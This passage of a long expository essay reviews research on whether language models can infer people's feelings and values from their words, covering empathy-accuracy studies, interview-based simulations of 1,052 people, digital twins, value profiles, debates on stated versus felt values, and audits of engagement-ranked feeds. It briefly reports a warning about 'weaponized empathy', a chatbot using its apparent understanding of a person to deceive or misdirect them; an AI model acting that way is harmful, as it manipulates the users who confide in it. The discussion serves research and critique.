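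The psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to scores of this kind in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains, two people who always tick the middle of the scale will appear to understand each other very well. The free answers that Hall and Schmid Mast collected avoid this problem, so their study is the better guide to what words can convey.

Their transcripts may lead us to underestimate what a diary can convey, since students arguing about films had no reason to mention that they were bored. A diarist often writes to say how she felt, and she isn't limited to 28 seconds. But she can also leave things out more easily than someone in a live argument.

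### Tests of models

Researchers have given language models related tests that are scored against different answers. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave small and large models standard psychological tests of empathy. The models did well on cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) but scored well below people on affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The second result is hard to interpret because a model's writing is poor evidence of whether it feels anything.

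In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Groh (2025) had models, experts and paid online workers assess 200 real conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. This tests whether a model can judge how empathic a reply is, but not whether it knows how the person with the problem felt. A reply can sound kind and still completely misunderstand that person. Williams and Rosman mention earlier work in which raters found AI-generated answers to medical questions more empathic than doctors' answers, but those ratings also don't show whether the AI understood how the people asking felt.

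Researchers could make a closer comparison by giving models the transcripts that Hall and Schmid Mast used and having coders score the answers without knowing which came from people. A model that scored well above 6.12 would be better than those student readers at using someone's words to infer what they report. Researchers could then add a few pages of each speaker's diary to see whether knowing the person helped. They would need new recordings if the old ones were in the training data.

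### Whether the reports are right

All these scores treat what people say about themselves as the correct answer. Timothy Wilson, who later worked with Gilbert on the speed dates, and Richard Nisbett gave a reason to doubt this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why anyone would act that way, and that an onlooker could supply the same theory.

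This is a bigger problem for reasons than for feelings. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, emotions and plans, but doubted that people can observe the processes that lead to a judgement or choice. Luard said that she couldn't face the graves, and her explanation was that it was better to see the men like that than in their last days. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, we can give more weight to the remark than to the explanation. The explanation may be true, but many people would say the same about visiting a grave.

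The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagree about whether people can describe even their feelings accurately. In Hurlburt's method, a volunteer carries a device that beeps at random times. At each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it, and within a day Hurlburt interviews her about those moments. For *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), the two interviewed a young woman they call Melanie and argued about how much of her account to believe.

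Hurlburt agrees that people are often wrong when they generalise about their inner lives, such as when they say they always think in words. He thinks they can describe single moments accurately if they do it soon afterwards, have practised, and have an interviewer who helps them set aside their assumptions. Schwitzgebel thinks that assumptions can still get in, from the volunteer or from the interviewer's questions, and that nobody can check the description against the experience. He points out elsewhere that many Americans in the 1950s said they dreamed in black and white, whereas few do now. He suspects that black-and-white films changed what people said about their dreams more than they changed the dreams.

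Almost no published account is written under conditions as strict as Hurlburt's. Luard wrote within hours or days, but many memoirists write decades later, and nobody questions them about single moments. According to Harvard Magazine, Gilbert also wants recent reports, because people misremember how happy they were. The speed daters in his study gave their ratings right after a five-minute date, so they had little time to forget.

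Mistakes in a report can make an observer look less accurate than they are. If the observer's mistakes have nothing to do with the speaker's, then in a simple linear model

correlation(inference, report) = correlation(inference, feeling) × correlation(feeling, report)

If the reports correlate at 0.7 with what people felt, an observer whose inferences correlate at 0.9 with those feelings would score 0.63 against the reports. An observer who knew every feeling perfectly would score only 0.7.

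If the speaker and the observer make the same mistake, the score is too high instead. For example, one of the students arguing about films might have been anxious but said "fine, whatever". When he hears these words on the recording, he forgets the anxiety and writes that he was bored. Someone who reads the transcript and also concludes that he was bored earns full marks, although both are wrong. Hall and Schmid Mast accept that this could have favoured the participants who had access to the words. They think it fairly unlikely, because they had told the speakers to report only what they distinctly remembered, but they can't rule it out.

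The risk is greater for a language model, because it learns about feelings from the same kind of reports that researchers would use to score it. A model trained on shoppers' explanations would predict that a woman chose the stockings for their fabric, and she would agree. Researchers could discover the mistake only by checking something other than what she says, such as whether she still picks the same pair after they move it to the left. More diaries would reduce errors that vary between writers, but if most people in the 1950s were wrong about the colour of their dreams, a model trained on a million of their diaries would be wrong too.

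## Predicting a person's values from interviews and conversations

To predict how a person's feelings about something differ from other people's, a model needs information about that person as well as about how people usually feel. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) collected two-hour interviews from 1,052 American adults and tested how well a model could use them to answer questions as each person.

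An AI interviewed the participants by voice. It followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a large sociological interview study, and added its own follow-up questions. It first asked for each participant's life story, then covered family, neighbourhood, politics, race, health, religion, money and work. The final question, with a time limit of 80 seconds, was "What do you value the most in your life?" Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

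They then answered the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put her transcript in the model's prompt and told the model to answer as she would. The model doesn't train on the transcript. Reading it in the prompt is much easier than learning about her from a diary that is a tiny part of a training corpus. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and used GPT-4o. The researchers have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures below come from the rerun unless labeled GPT-4o.

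### Scoring against a person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so we can't expect a model to match every answer they gave. The original score allows for this:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

Suppose a woman answers 150 survey questions, and two weeks later gives the same answer to 120 of them, or 80%. If the model matches 105 of her original answers, or 70%, its normalised score is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. The real averages were similar. When given the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of people's answers, people matched 79.5% of their own, and the normalised score was 0.88. The paper's 2024 version reported 0.85 for GPT-4o. The current version leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, and reports 0.83 for GPT-4o on the remaining 150.

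Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would match 59.3% of answers, which is a score of about 0.75 on this scale. Because a method that uses no information about the individual can score that high, a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the model has learned 88% of what there is to know about someone.

A score of 1 isn't the maximum either. Imagine a yes-or-no question to which a woman says yes nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability

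0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, for a score of 0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10. A model that knew her settled view could predict her better than she repeats herself. This matters for values, since a value is what she would stand by and not what she happened to say on one afternoon.

### Attitudes, personality and games

The table compares five kinds of information about a person. The demographic facts were age, gender, race, political ideology and party.

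| What the model had | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Their other questionnaire answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

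On the survey, predictions based on the interview were 9 points better than those based on demographic facts, which closed nearly half of the 19-point gap between the demographic predictions and how consistently people answered the survey themselves. Predictions based on the self-written paragraph were no better than the demographic ones. Participants had described themselves as they might to a stranger, and such a description apparently adds little to what a model can predict about their opinions from their age and party.

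The interview helped less with moral opinions than it did overall. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether the interview transcript stated or implied the answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated about 10% of the answers and stated or implied 41%. For facts and behaviours, such as whether someone has a supervisor, they stated or implied 70%. For social and moral attitudes, they stated 1% and stated or implied 24%. When the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer, the model still did about 5 points better with the interview than with demographic facts.

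Some of the inferences also depend on group tendencies. A participant who said "I've been on disability for about 17 years" almost certainly has no supervisor at work. But another participant's view of the death penalty was inferred from their statement that they were very liberal on nearly everything. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on what liberals tend to think and would be wrong for a liberal who disagrees with most others on this issue.

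The personality correlations make the predictions look more accurate than they were. The researchers computed a correlation for each person across five traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can do well by giving everyone a typical profile. A model given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, but its average error was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The error fell to 0.57 with the interview and to 0.47 with the interview plus questionnaire answers. When people retook the personality test two weeks later, their scores differed from their first ones by an average of 0.30 points.

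The interview didn't help predict people's choices in the games. In one, the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The others involved trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and none of the prompted simulations did clearly better. With GPT-4o, the interview gave a slightly lower error than demographic facts (0.284 against 0.304) but about the same error as the self-written paragraph (0.287).

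The participants' choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so there was something to predict. But none of the participants said in their interviews how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations were also more likely than people to choose the option that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show which values people express but not what they do when money is at stake, a gap that psychologists have studied separately. These were unusual situations, though. A woman's account of caring for her father may be a much better guide to what she would do for a sick neighbour than to what she would give an anonymous player.

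### Cutting the interview down

The researchers then removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk. Accuracy on the survey fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview gave about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts. The correlation for personality fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

They also had a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts and removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy was 68.7% and the personality correlation was 0.82, almost as good as with the full text. So for these questions, little of the useful information was in people's choice of words. The kind of trace found in Luard's diary could still matter, because a summary can record that someone took lilac to twelve graves or kept returning to the subject.

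Predicting someone's answers to a survey with a few fixed choices per question takes only a rough picture of the person, so success at this doesn't show that 24 minutes of their life story is nearly as good as two hours. The missing 96 minutes might include the night that made a nurse determined that none of her patients should die alone. Omitting that night wouldn't make the predictions less accurate if no survey question was about dying patients.

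### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building them. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other topics over three rounds. In a fourth round, participants repeated some of the tasks, and their answers were about 82% consistent with their earlier ones. Twins built from this data predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' own consistency.

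This is very close to the score for interviews, but most of the held-out tasks were well-known experiments that may be described in the models' training data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 further studies. Many of these studies were new, and together they measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each person, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

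The score for accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, that is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The results were:

- 0.748 for twins with all the earlier answers
- 0.746 for twins with demographic facts only
- 0.734 for the model with no information about the person
- 0.629 for random answers

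Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and preferences had improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers across all participants. The average correlation was 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence, and 0.15 with demographic facts only. Like the observers of emotion, a twin can get the pattern right without its predictions being any closer on average. If two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4, predicting 3 and 5 is no closer than predicting 3 for both, but it shows who feels less in control.

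Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them across questions for each person. For example, a model might predict that everyone will rate the importance of honesty, comfort and fame at 9, 6 and 2. If Ann gives exactly those ratings and Beth gives 8, 7 and 3, the model's predictions correlate perfectly with Ann's ratings and at about 0.97 with Beth's. Yet the model has learned nothing about either woman, and its predictions can't show which of them cares more about honesty. Comparing across people is a more useful test of whether a model has learned one person's values rather than what most people value.

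The twins' mistakes were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Their answers tracked people's less well where one answer was more socially desirable than another. A twin of a war profiteer would probably give kinder answers than the profiteer would. Peng and colleagues say the slant could come from the training text, from later training on human feedback, or from developers' instructions to the model.

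The questionnaires may be part of the problem. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 people in the training data and all the earlier answers as input, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this model did with 180 people, although they were given nobody's answers to the new questions. So the twins used the information fairly well, and it may not have contained much more that would help. Someone's scores on 19 personality tests may not predict whether she would share a particular article.

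The rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 gives a more favourable picture. Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 people with a simulation that had no information about anyone. With demographic facts, the simulations matched this generic one on 75% of the survey questions and the real person on 61%. With the interview and questionnaire answers they matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%, reversing what Peng's group had found. (Three of these researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data beforehand.)

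A better model may explain some of the difference, but Peng's group also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results than with GPT-4.1. The kind of question probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks for opinions on familiar public issues, and a person's other opinions predict those well. Peng's studies often asked for reactions to something people hadn't seen before. Running those studies with people who had also given long interviews would show whether a life story helps where questionnaires didn't. *InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real people from existing public interviews, which would make such tests cheaper, but it notes that the field still lacks datasets and evaluation methods for doing this at scale.

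### Value profiles

A twin's prompt can run to more than 100,000 characters, and few people would read it all to check what the model is relying on. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2025) instead use one model to write a brief description of the values that might explain a person's ratings of various texts. For someone who has judged whether online comments are offensive, the description might be that she puts free speech above politeness but makes an exception for insults aimed at children. A second model is given only this description and a new comment, and estimates the probability of each rating she might choose.

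To find out how much a description is worth, they measured how far it reduced the penalty for wrong predictions, which is the same penalty as in pretraining:

information in a description = average penalty without it − average penalty with it

They made the same calculation for the person's past ratings. Dividing the profile's result by this one gives the share of predictive information that remains after a model turns the ratings into a profile. Suppose the penalty is 1.50 bits with no information about the rater, 1.30 bits with her past ratings and 1.35 bits with the profile. The ratings reduce the penalty by 0.20 bits and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the information. In their experiments, profiles kept more than 70% and predicted ratings better than demographic facts did, though less well than past ratings.

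The 70% is a share of what the ratings reveal, which may be a small part of what the person values. In the example, the ratings removed only 0.20 of the 1.50 bits of uncertainty, so a profile that kept everything the ratings reveal would still leave 1.30 bits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues more broadly that every digital twin loses something, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

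A profile can also predict a person's ratings well and still be wrong about the reason for them. Someone who always marks insults to nurses as offensive may care about respect for caregivers, or she may be a nurse who is tired of being insulted. Either description could predict her ratings of such comments equally well. A written profile has the advantage that she can read it and say which is true. If she changes the text, the predictions change in ways that fit the new wording.

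People also disagree about which values a piece of writing expresses. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, had five people label the values in 50 short comments on Dutch energy policy, and their agreement was barely above chance. A small language model predicted each person's labels better when it was also given the sentiments, emotions, arguments and topics that the person had marked in the same comment and in similar ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its average score rose from 0.22 to about 0.35 with ten such examples. This is weak evidence because the study had only five people, and a fair test would check whether a person's own markings help more than somebody else's. But if readers disagree this much about short comments, we should expect it to be hard to judge whether a model has correctly identified the values in a memoir.

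### Asking people whether the model got them right

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let people judge the model's account of them. Twenty participants, with occupations from guitarist to historian, texted a chatbot called Day for a month about whatever they liked. They averaged about 159 exchanges each. Each then had a two-hour interview that tested three of the model's abilities.

- **Extract:** the model picked out topics from the chats and drew them as a graph. It placed each topic near a part of life such as work or family, coloured it by how positively the person had spoken of it, and linked it to the messages it came from.
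- **Embody:** the model answered questions involving values as the participant would. It produced several versions from different evidence and instructions, and participants judged them blind.
- **Explain:** the model gave its reasoning for what it had concluded about them.

For each participant, the model also filled in Shalom Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, a standard survey that scores people on 19 values such as tradition and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself). The model's scores agreed moderately with people's own, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. This may be because people seldom tell a chatbot about the traditions they keep, while complaining about a boss makes them sound independent. The bias could also come from the model itself, as seems to have happened with the digital twins.

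Participants liked seeing themselves from outside, and some of the connections in the graph were new to them. They most readily accepted answers the model gave on their behalf when the answers matched both their position and how strongly they would have expressed it. They objected when the model overemphasized things they had happened to mention, missed a cultural nuance, or reduced them to a type. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model went so far as to conclude that a user hadn't voted, based on the user's irritation about politics and a complaint about being bored at work on election day.

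By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that it can, because people easily accept descriptions of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. The participants in Yun and colleagues' study had better grounds for their judgement, since they could trace each topic back to their own messages. Their objections are perhaps more informative than their approval, because people who reject a claim about themselves usually have a particular reason.

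Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", where a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect them. The swindler with the fake relics would learn far more about one particular widow from a month of her casual chats than from Luard's diary.

### The objections of qualitative researchers

In "Simulacrum of Stories" (2025), Shivani Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 qualitative researchers and had them question a language model as if it were a participant. The interviewees began sceptical and were surprised at how closely the model's stories resembled ones they had heard from real people. But as the conversations went on, they found that its answers lacked depth and context and gave little sense of a real life behind them. They also objected that using simulated participants gives real people no chance to consent or to influence how a study describes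 them, and that it could discredit qualitative research.

A simulation built from a real interview avoids some of this because it draws on the person's own story. The participants in the interview study consented and have 25 years to ask the researchers to delete their data. But someone who agrees to be simulated doesn't get to approve each answer the simulation gives. In an interview, a person can decline a question, say that it rests on a false assumption, or ask for time to think, while the survey simulation has to choose one of the options.

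The objection matters especially for values because people often work out what they care about while talking. Suppose an interviewer asks a nurse why she stays late with dying patients. She first says it is her duty, then corrects herself and says it is because her mother died alone. A model that predicts "duty" correctly predicts her first answer, but she reached the better one through a conversation that the simulation would have replaced. A very good model might predict both answers, but the nurse would still have learned nothing about herself, and she couldn't have told the researcher that the second answer wasn't quite right either.

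### What a correct prediction establishes

Apart from the choices in the games and some of the experiments, the models predicted only what people say about themselves or their opinions. When a model correctly predicts that a nurse will agree that nobody should die alone, it has predicted her survey answer. Her giving the same answer two weeks later doesn't establish that she means it. A man who gives very little may still describe himself as generous every time he is asked, and a model could easily predict that he will.

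A model may also predict a person's answer correctly without identifying the value behind it. Two people might oppose the death penalty, one because courts make mistakes and the other because she thinks the state should never kill. A model given the fact that both are liberals can predict both answers, but it would need their reasons to predict their views on executing a murderer whose guilt is beyond doubt. Researchers could test this by choosing pairs of people who give the same answer for different reasons, then changing the question so that those reasons lead to different answers. If a model given the interviews predicted whose answer would change, and a model given only demographic facts and earlier answers didn't, the interviews would have provided some information about values.

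A further test could check whether a model can predict the values people stand by on reflection. Participants would answer a hard question immediately, then again a week later, after reading opposing arguments and discussing the question with someone. The model would predict both answers from an interview recorded beforehand. If it predicted the second answer better than the first, that would be good evidence that it had learned something more lasting than a habit of speech. The second answer would still be a statement, but of the kind people have the most reason to trust.

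Even excellent results on these tests wouldn't show that the model had adopted anyone's values. It answers as the nurse because her transcript is in the prompt, and it would answer as a war profiteer if the researchers used his transcript instead.

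## What people write and what they value

When a model has no one's transcript in its prompt, it relies on what it learned from everybody's writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this already gives it human values. He imagines a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". The model picks likely words, and people usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, so it continues with "evil" or "morally wrong and unjust". "OK" is so improbable that it practically never comes up. On this view, a model gives ethical answers by default, without needing a list of values to consult, because the values of the people it imitates shaped what they wrote.

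The example is easier than it looks because the word "innocent" already implies that the killing is wrong. People who defend a killing rarely call the victims innocent. They say that the victims were enemies, or that the deaths were regrettable but necessary. A pacifist and a general who has just ordered the shelling of a town could both finish the sentence with "wrong". To tell them apart, a model needs information about whom each considers innocent and what each would accept in exchange for a life. People have written plenty about these questions too, but they disagree on the answers.

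The completion also depends on what comes before it. If the sentence belongs to a villain's speech in a novel, a good predictor completes it as the villain would. Heylighen accepts that developers still need guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse requests such as those for bomb-making instructions, and that users sometimes get around them. But he concludes that the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, doesn't apply to language models. His example isn't enough to support this conclusion, because the swindler who sells fake relics would also complete the sentence correctly.

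### What people say is good

Critics object that even a model that could perfectly predict what anyone would say about their values in any situation would have learned only what people say. Children, for example, learn early what they are supposed to say about sharing but still want the toy. Words are easier to fake than motives, so pressure from parents, employers and neighbours probably changes what people say more than what they pursue. Someone who noticed this difference between her own words and motives would have a reason not to entrust the future to an AI that aims at whatever people say they approve of.

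One answer is that upbringing changes what people want as well as what they say. If so, a record of what a society tells its members is also evidence of what they came to care about. That evidence is stronger the more often people adopt the values they are taught.

In the LessWrong post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) distinguishes a person's values from goodness. He identifies a person's values with whatever produces a feeling of yearning when they imagine it, which he calls "yumminess". His own list includes a great night of dancing, a mathematical theory of how minds work inside, and sitting alone on his balcony watching the city. He uses "goodness" for the messages people spread about what others should value. Parents, teachers, religious figures and films taught him not to steal, to share with other children and not to pick his nose. Some of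 these rules help everybody by making people easier to trust, but he suspects that others persist because they make children easier to manage.

If Wentworth is right, training text is full of Goodness, because the messages people spread are the most likely to be written down. But people also write about what they long for, as he did in the same post. A model trained on this text gets both kinds without labels, and the same words can appear in either. Someone who writes "I love looking after my mother" may be describing a yearning or repeating what a good daughter is supposed to say.

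Wentworth would check which parts of Goodness are useful before dropping the rest, rather than ignore it altogether. He describes a man called Albert who throws it out, does whatever appeals to him at the moment, and ends up broke, friendless or in prison. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, he adds that people can keep the good parts of Goodness without accepting most of it. A reader asked how anyone would identify the good parts, which is also a fair question about a model learning from text.

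Several readers thought Wentworth had drawn the line in the wrong place. Steven Byrnes described a twelve-year-old girl who adores crop tops with giant sweatpants because the older teenagers she admires wear them. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. She also has a cosy way of arranging her pillows that she has never mentioned to anyone. She got the messages about clothes and kindness from other people, but she has come to value only the clothes. Wentworth agreed that a message becomes part of someone's values once it triggers the yearning by itself. So we can't tell whether a value is real by asking whether the person picked it up from others, and a model can't dismiss a sentence merely because many people have written it.

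Another reader has thought about helping sick friends and endorses it as a value. When he imagines buying groceries for a sick friend and delivering them, he feels no yearning, only annoyance. On Wentworth's account, helping sick friends therefore isn't one of his values. But it is one if a value is something a person would stand by on reflection, and in that case his written statement is a better guide to it than his feelings about the errand.

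A harder pair of cases involves a heroin addict and a gay man, each living among people who condemn what he wants. Both feel a strong yearning that conflicts with Goodness, so Wentworth's account treats them alike. The commenter who raised the cases thinks they differ, because the addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, whereas a man who hates himself for being gay is mistaken about what he would want to want. Both men might write "I wish I didn't feel this" in their diaries, and a reader couldn't tell from that sentence alone which man wrote it. Later writing could help, since memoirs by people who gave up heroin probably express relief at no longer wanting it more often than memoirs by gay men express regret at no longer fighting their feelings. A collection of life stories may therefore include conclusions people reached on reflection that no single diary entry shows.

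Treating yearnings as values also has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants an AI to act on human values. One reader asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. He also accepted that in a world where practically everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people should, by their own values, torture them. Other readers pointed out that people once found wars of conquest glorious, and that hardly anyone who speaks of aligning AI with human values means to include a serial killer's. Developers would presumably want a model to learn what the sadist's parents taught him. It could learn that from a record of what people say is good, but not from a record of their yearnings, even a perfect one.

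### An audit of Twitter

Social media companies rank posts for each user, so they have to choose between ranking by what people say they want and ranking by what they do. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm relied on revealed preference, ranking posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by reposting, replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

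In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it caused in them, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they answered further questions about it.

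The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people may see an angry timeline even if the algorithm doesn't favor anger. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets, measured in standard deviations of each rating among the recent tweets.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
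| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with recent tweets. By that measure, users preferred the algorithm's choices. But when asked, they liked its choices only slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less. The political difference is modest, since if the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet chosen by the algorithm would rank below about 57% of the recent political ones. Still, it is the opposite of what the algorithm was supposed to achieve. Time spent may not reflect approval,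 because people can look at an insult for two minutes while furious that it exists.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and used the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. That is weaker evidence for favouring statements over behaviour than it seems, because the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the algorithm's, but about as many on the other side.

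It is hard to say which of these preferences people would stand by. A woman may sincerely want a fairer public debate and still answer "no" to each tweet that criticises her party. Her answers may express a considered wish to avoid politics she rejects, or the same reflex that makes her linger over an insult. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate. They also note that their pool of tweets was small and that the algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side for participants to accept. Participants also answered twenty sets of survey questions, which is tiring and leaves little time for reflection.

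In one variation, when readers wanted tweets equally, the researchers favoured those without hostility. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side. It worked because the researchers added their own judgement that hostility is bad, which was not in the clicks or the answers.

Newer evidence suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's stated values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. A language model labelled the posts available to each user with the 19 values from Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers compared each user's ranking of these values with how common each value was in posts from accounts the user followed. The average rank correlation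 was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

People's stated values correlated with the posts they reposted at 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans. For the posts they replied to, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm responds by showing them more of those posts. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and the data on people's own actions came from only 149 participants.

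The algorithm counts a reply as interest, but anyone who reads "this is a disgraceful thing to say about refugees" can see that its author objects to the post. The words correct the impression that the behavior alone would give, as they did when Luard had her flowers ready but stayed away from the graves. A language model trained on the text of replies has access to this information, but it also picks up the habits of people writing in anger, who may not endorse their tone the next morning.

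### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

It would be convenient if enough observation could show what a person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't, at least without further assumptions. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, assigns a value to every action in every situation, and so represents what the person wants. A planner, p, turns wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. If π stands for everything the person would do in every situation, then

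p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any π and any R, some p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

Take a woman who eats cake every night when she could have fruit. Here are four explanations of what she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
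| Cake | She picks what she wants most |
| Health | She gives in to sweet food in the evening |
| To avoid cake above all | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing | She eats cake out of pure habit |

All four predict cake tonight and cake tomorrow. Watching her for another year or in other situations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. An AI that tried to serve her couldn't rule out that it was working for the opposite of what she wants.

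When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains a full description of a person's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add "and they want to do exactly that". It takes just as little to start from a sensible explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and have them always choose what they want least.

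The explanation that most people would accept is longer because it has to include when she gives in, how often, and to which foods. Human biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue that the sensible one is long.

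Suppose the woman has also written that health matters most to her. Even if we ignore how vague that statement is, it doesn't settle whether she values health over cake, because writing it is one more action that the explanations can account for. She may want health, choose badly and report her values honestly. Or she may want cake, choose well, and write what sounds respectable or what she wrongly believes about herself.

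A calculation shows where the answer comes from. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that she puts health first and that she puts cake first. We assume that everyone who puts cake first eats it nightly, and that a quarter of those who put health first do so too, out of weakness. After seeing the cake, the probability that she puts health first is

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

Next we need to know how often each kind of person would write that health matters most. Assume that 80% of those who put health first would write it, and 20% of those who put cake first. Then the probability rises to

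(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 50%

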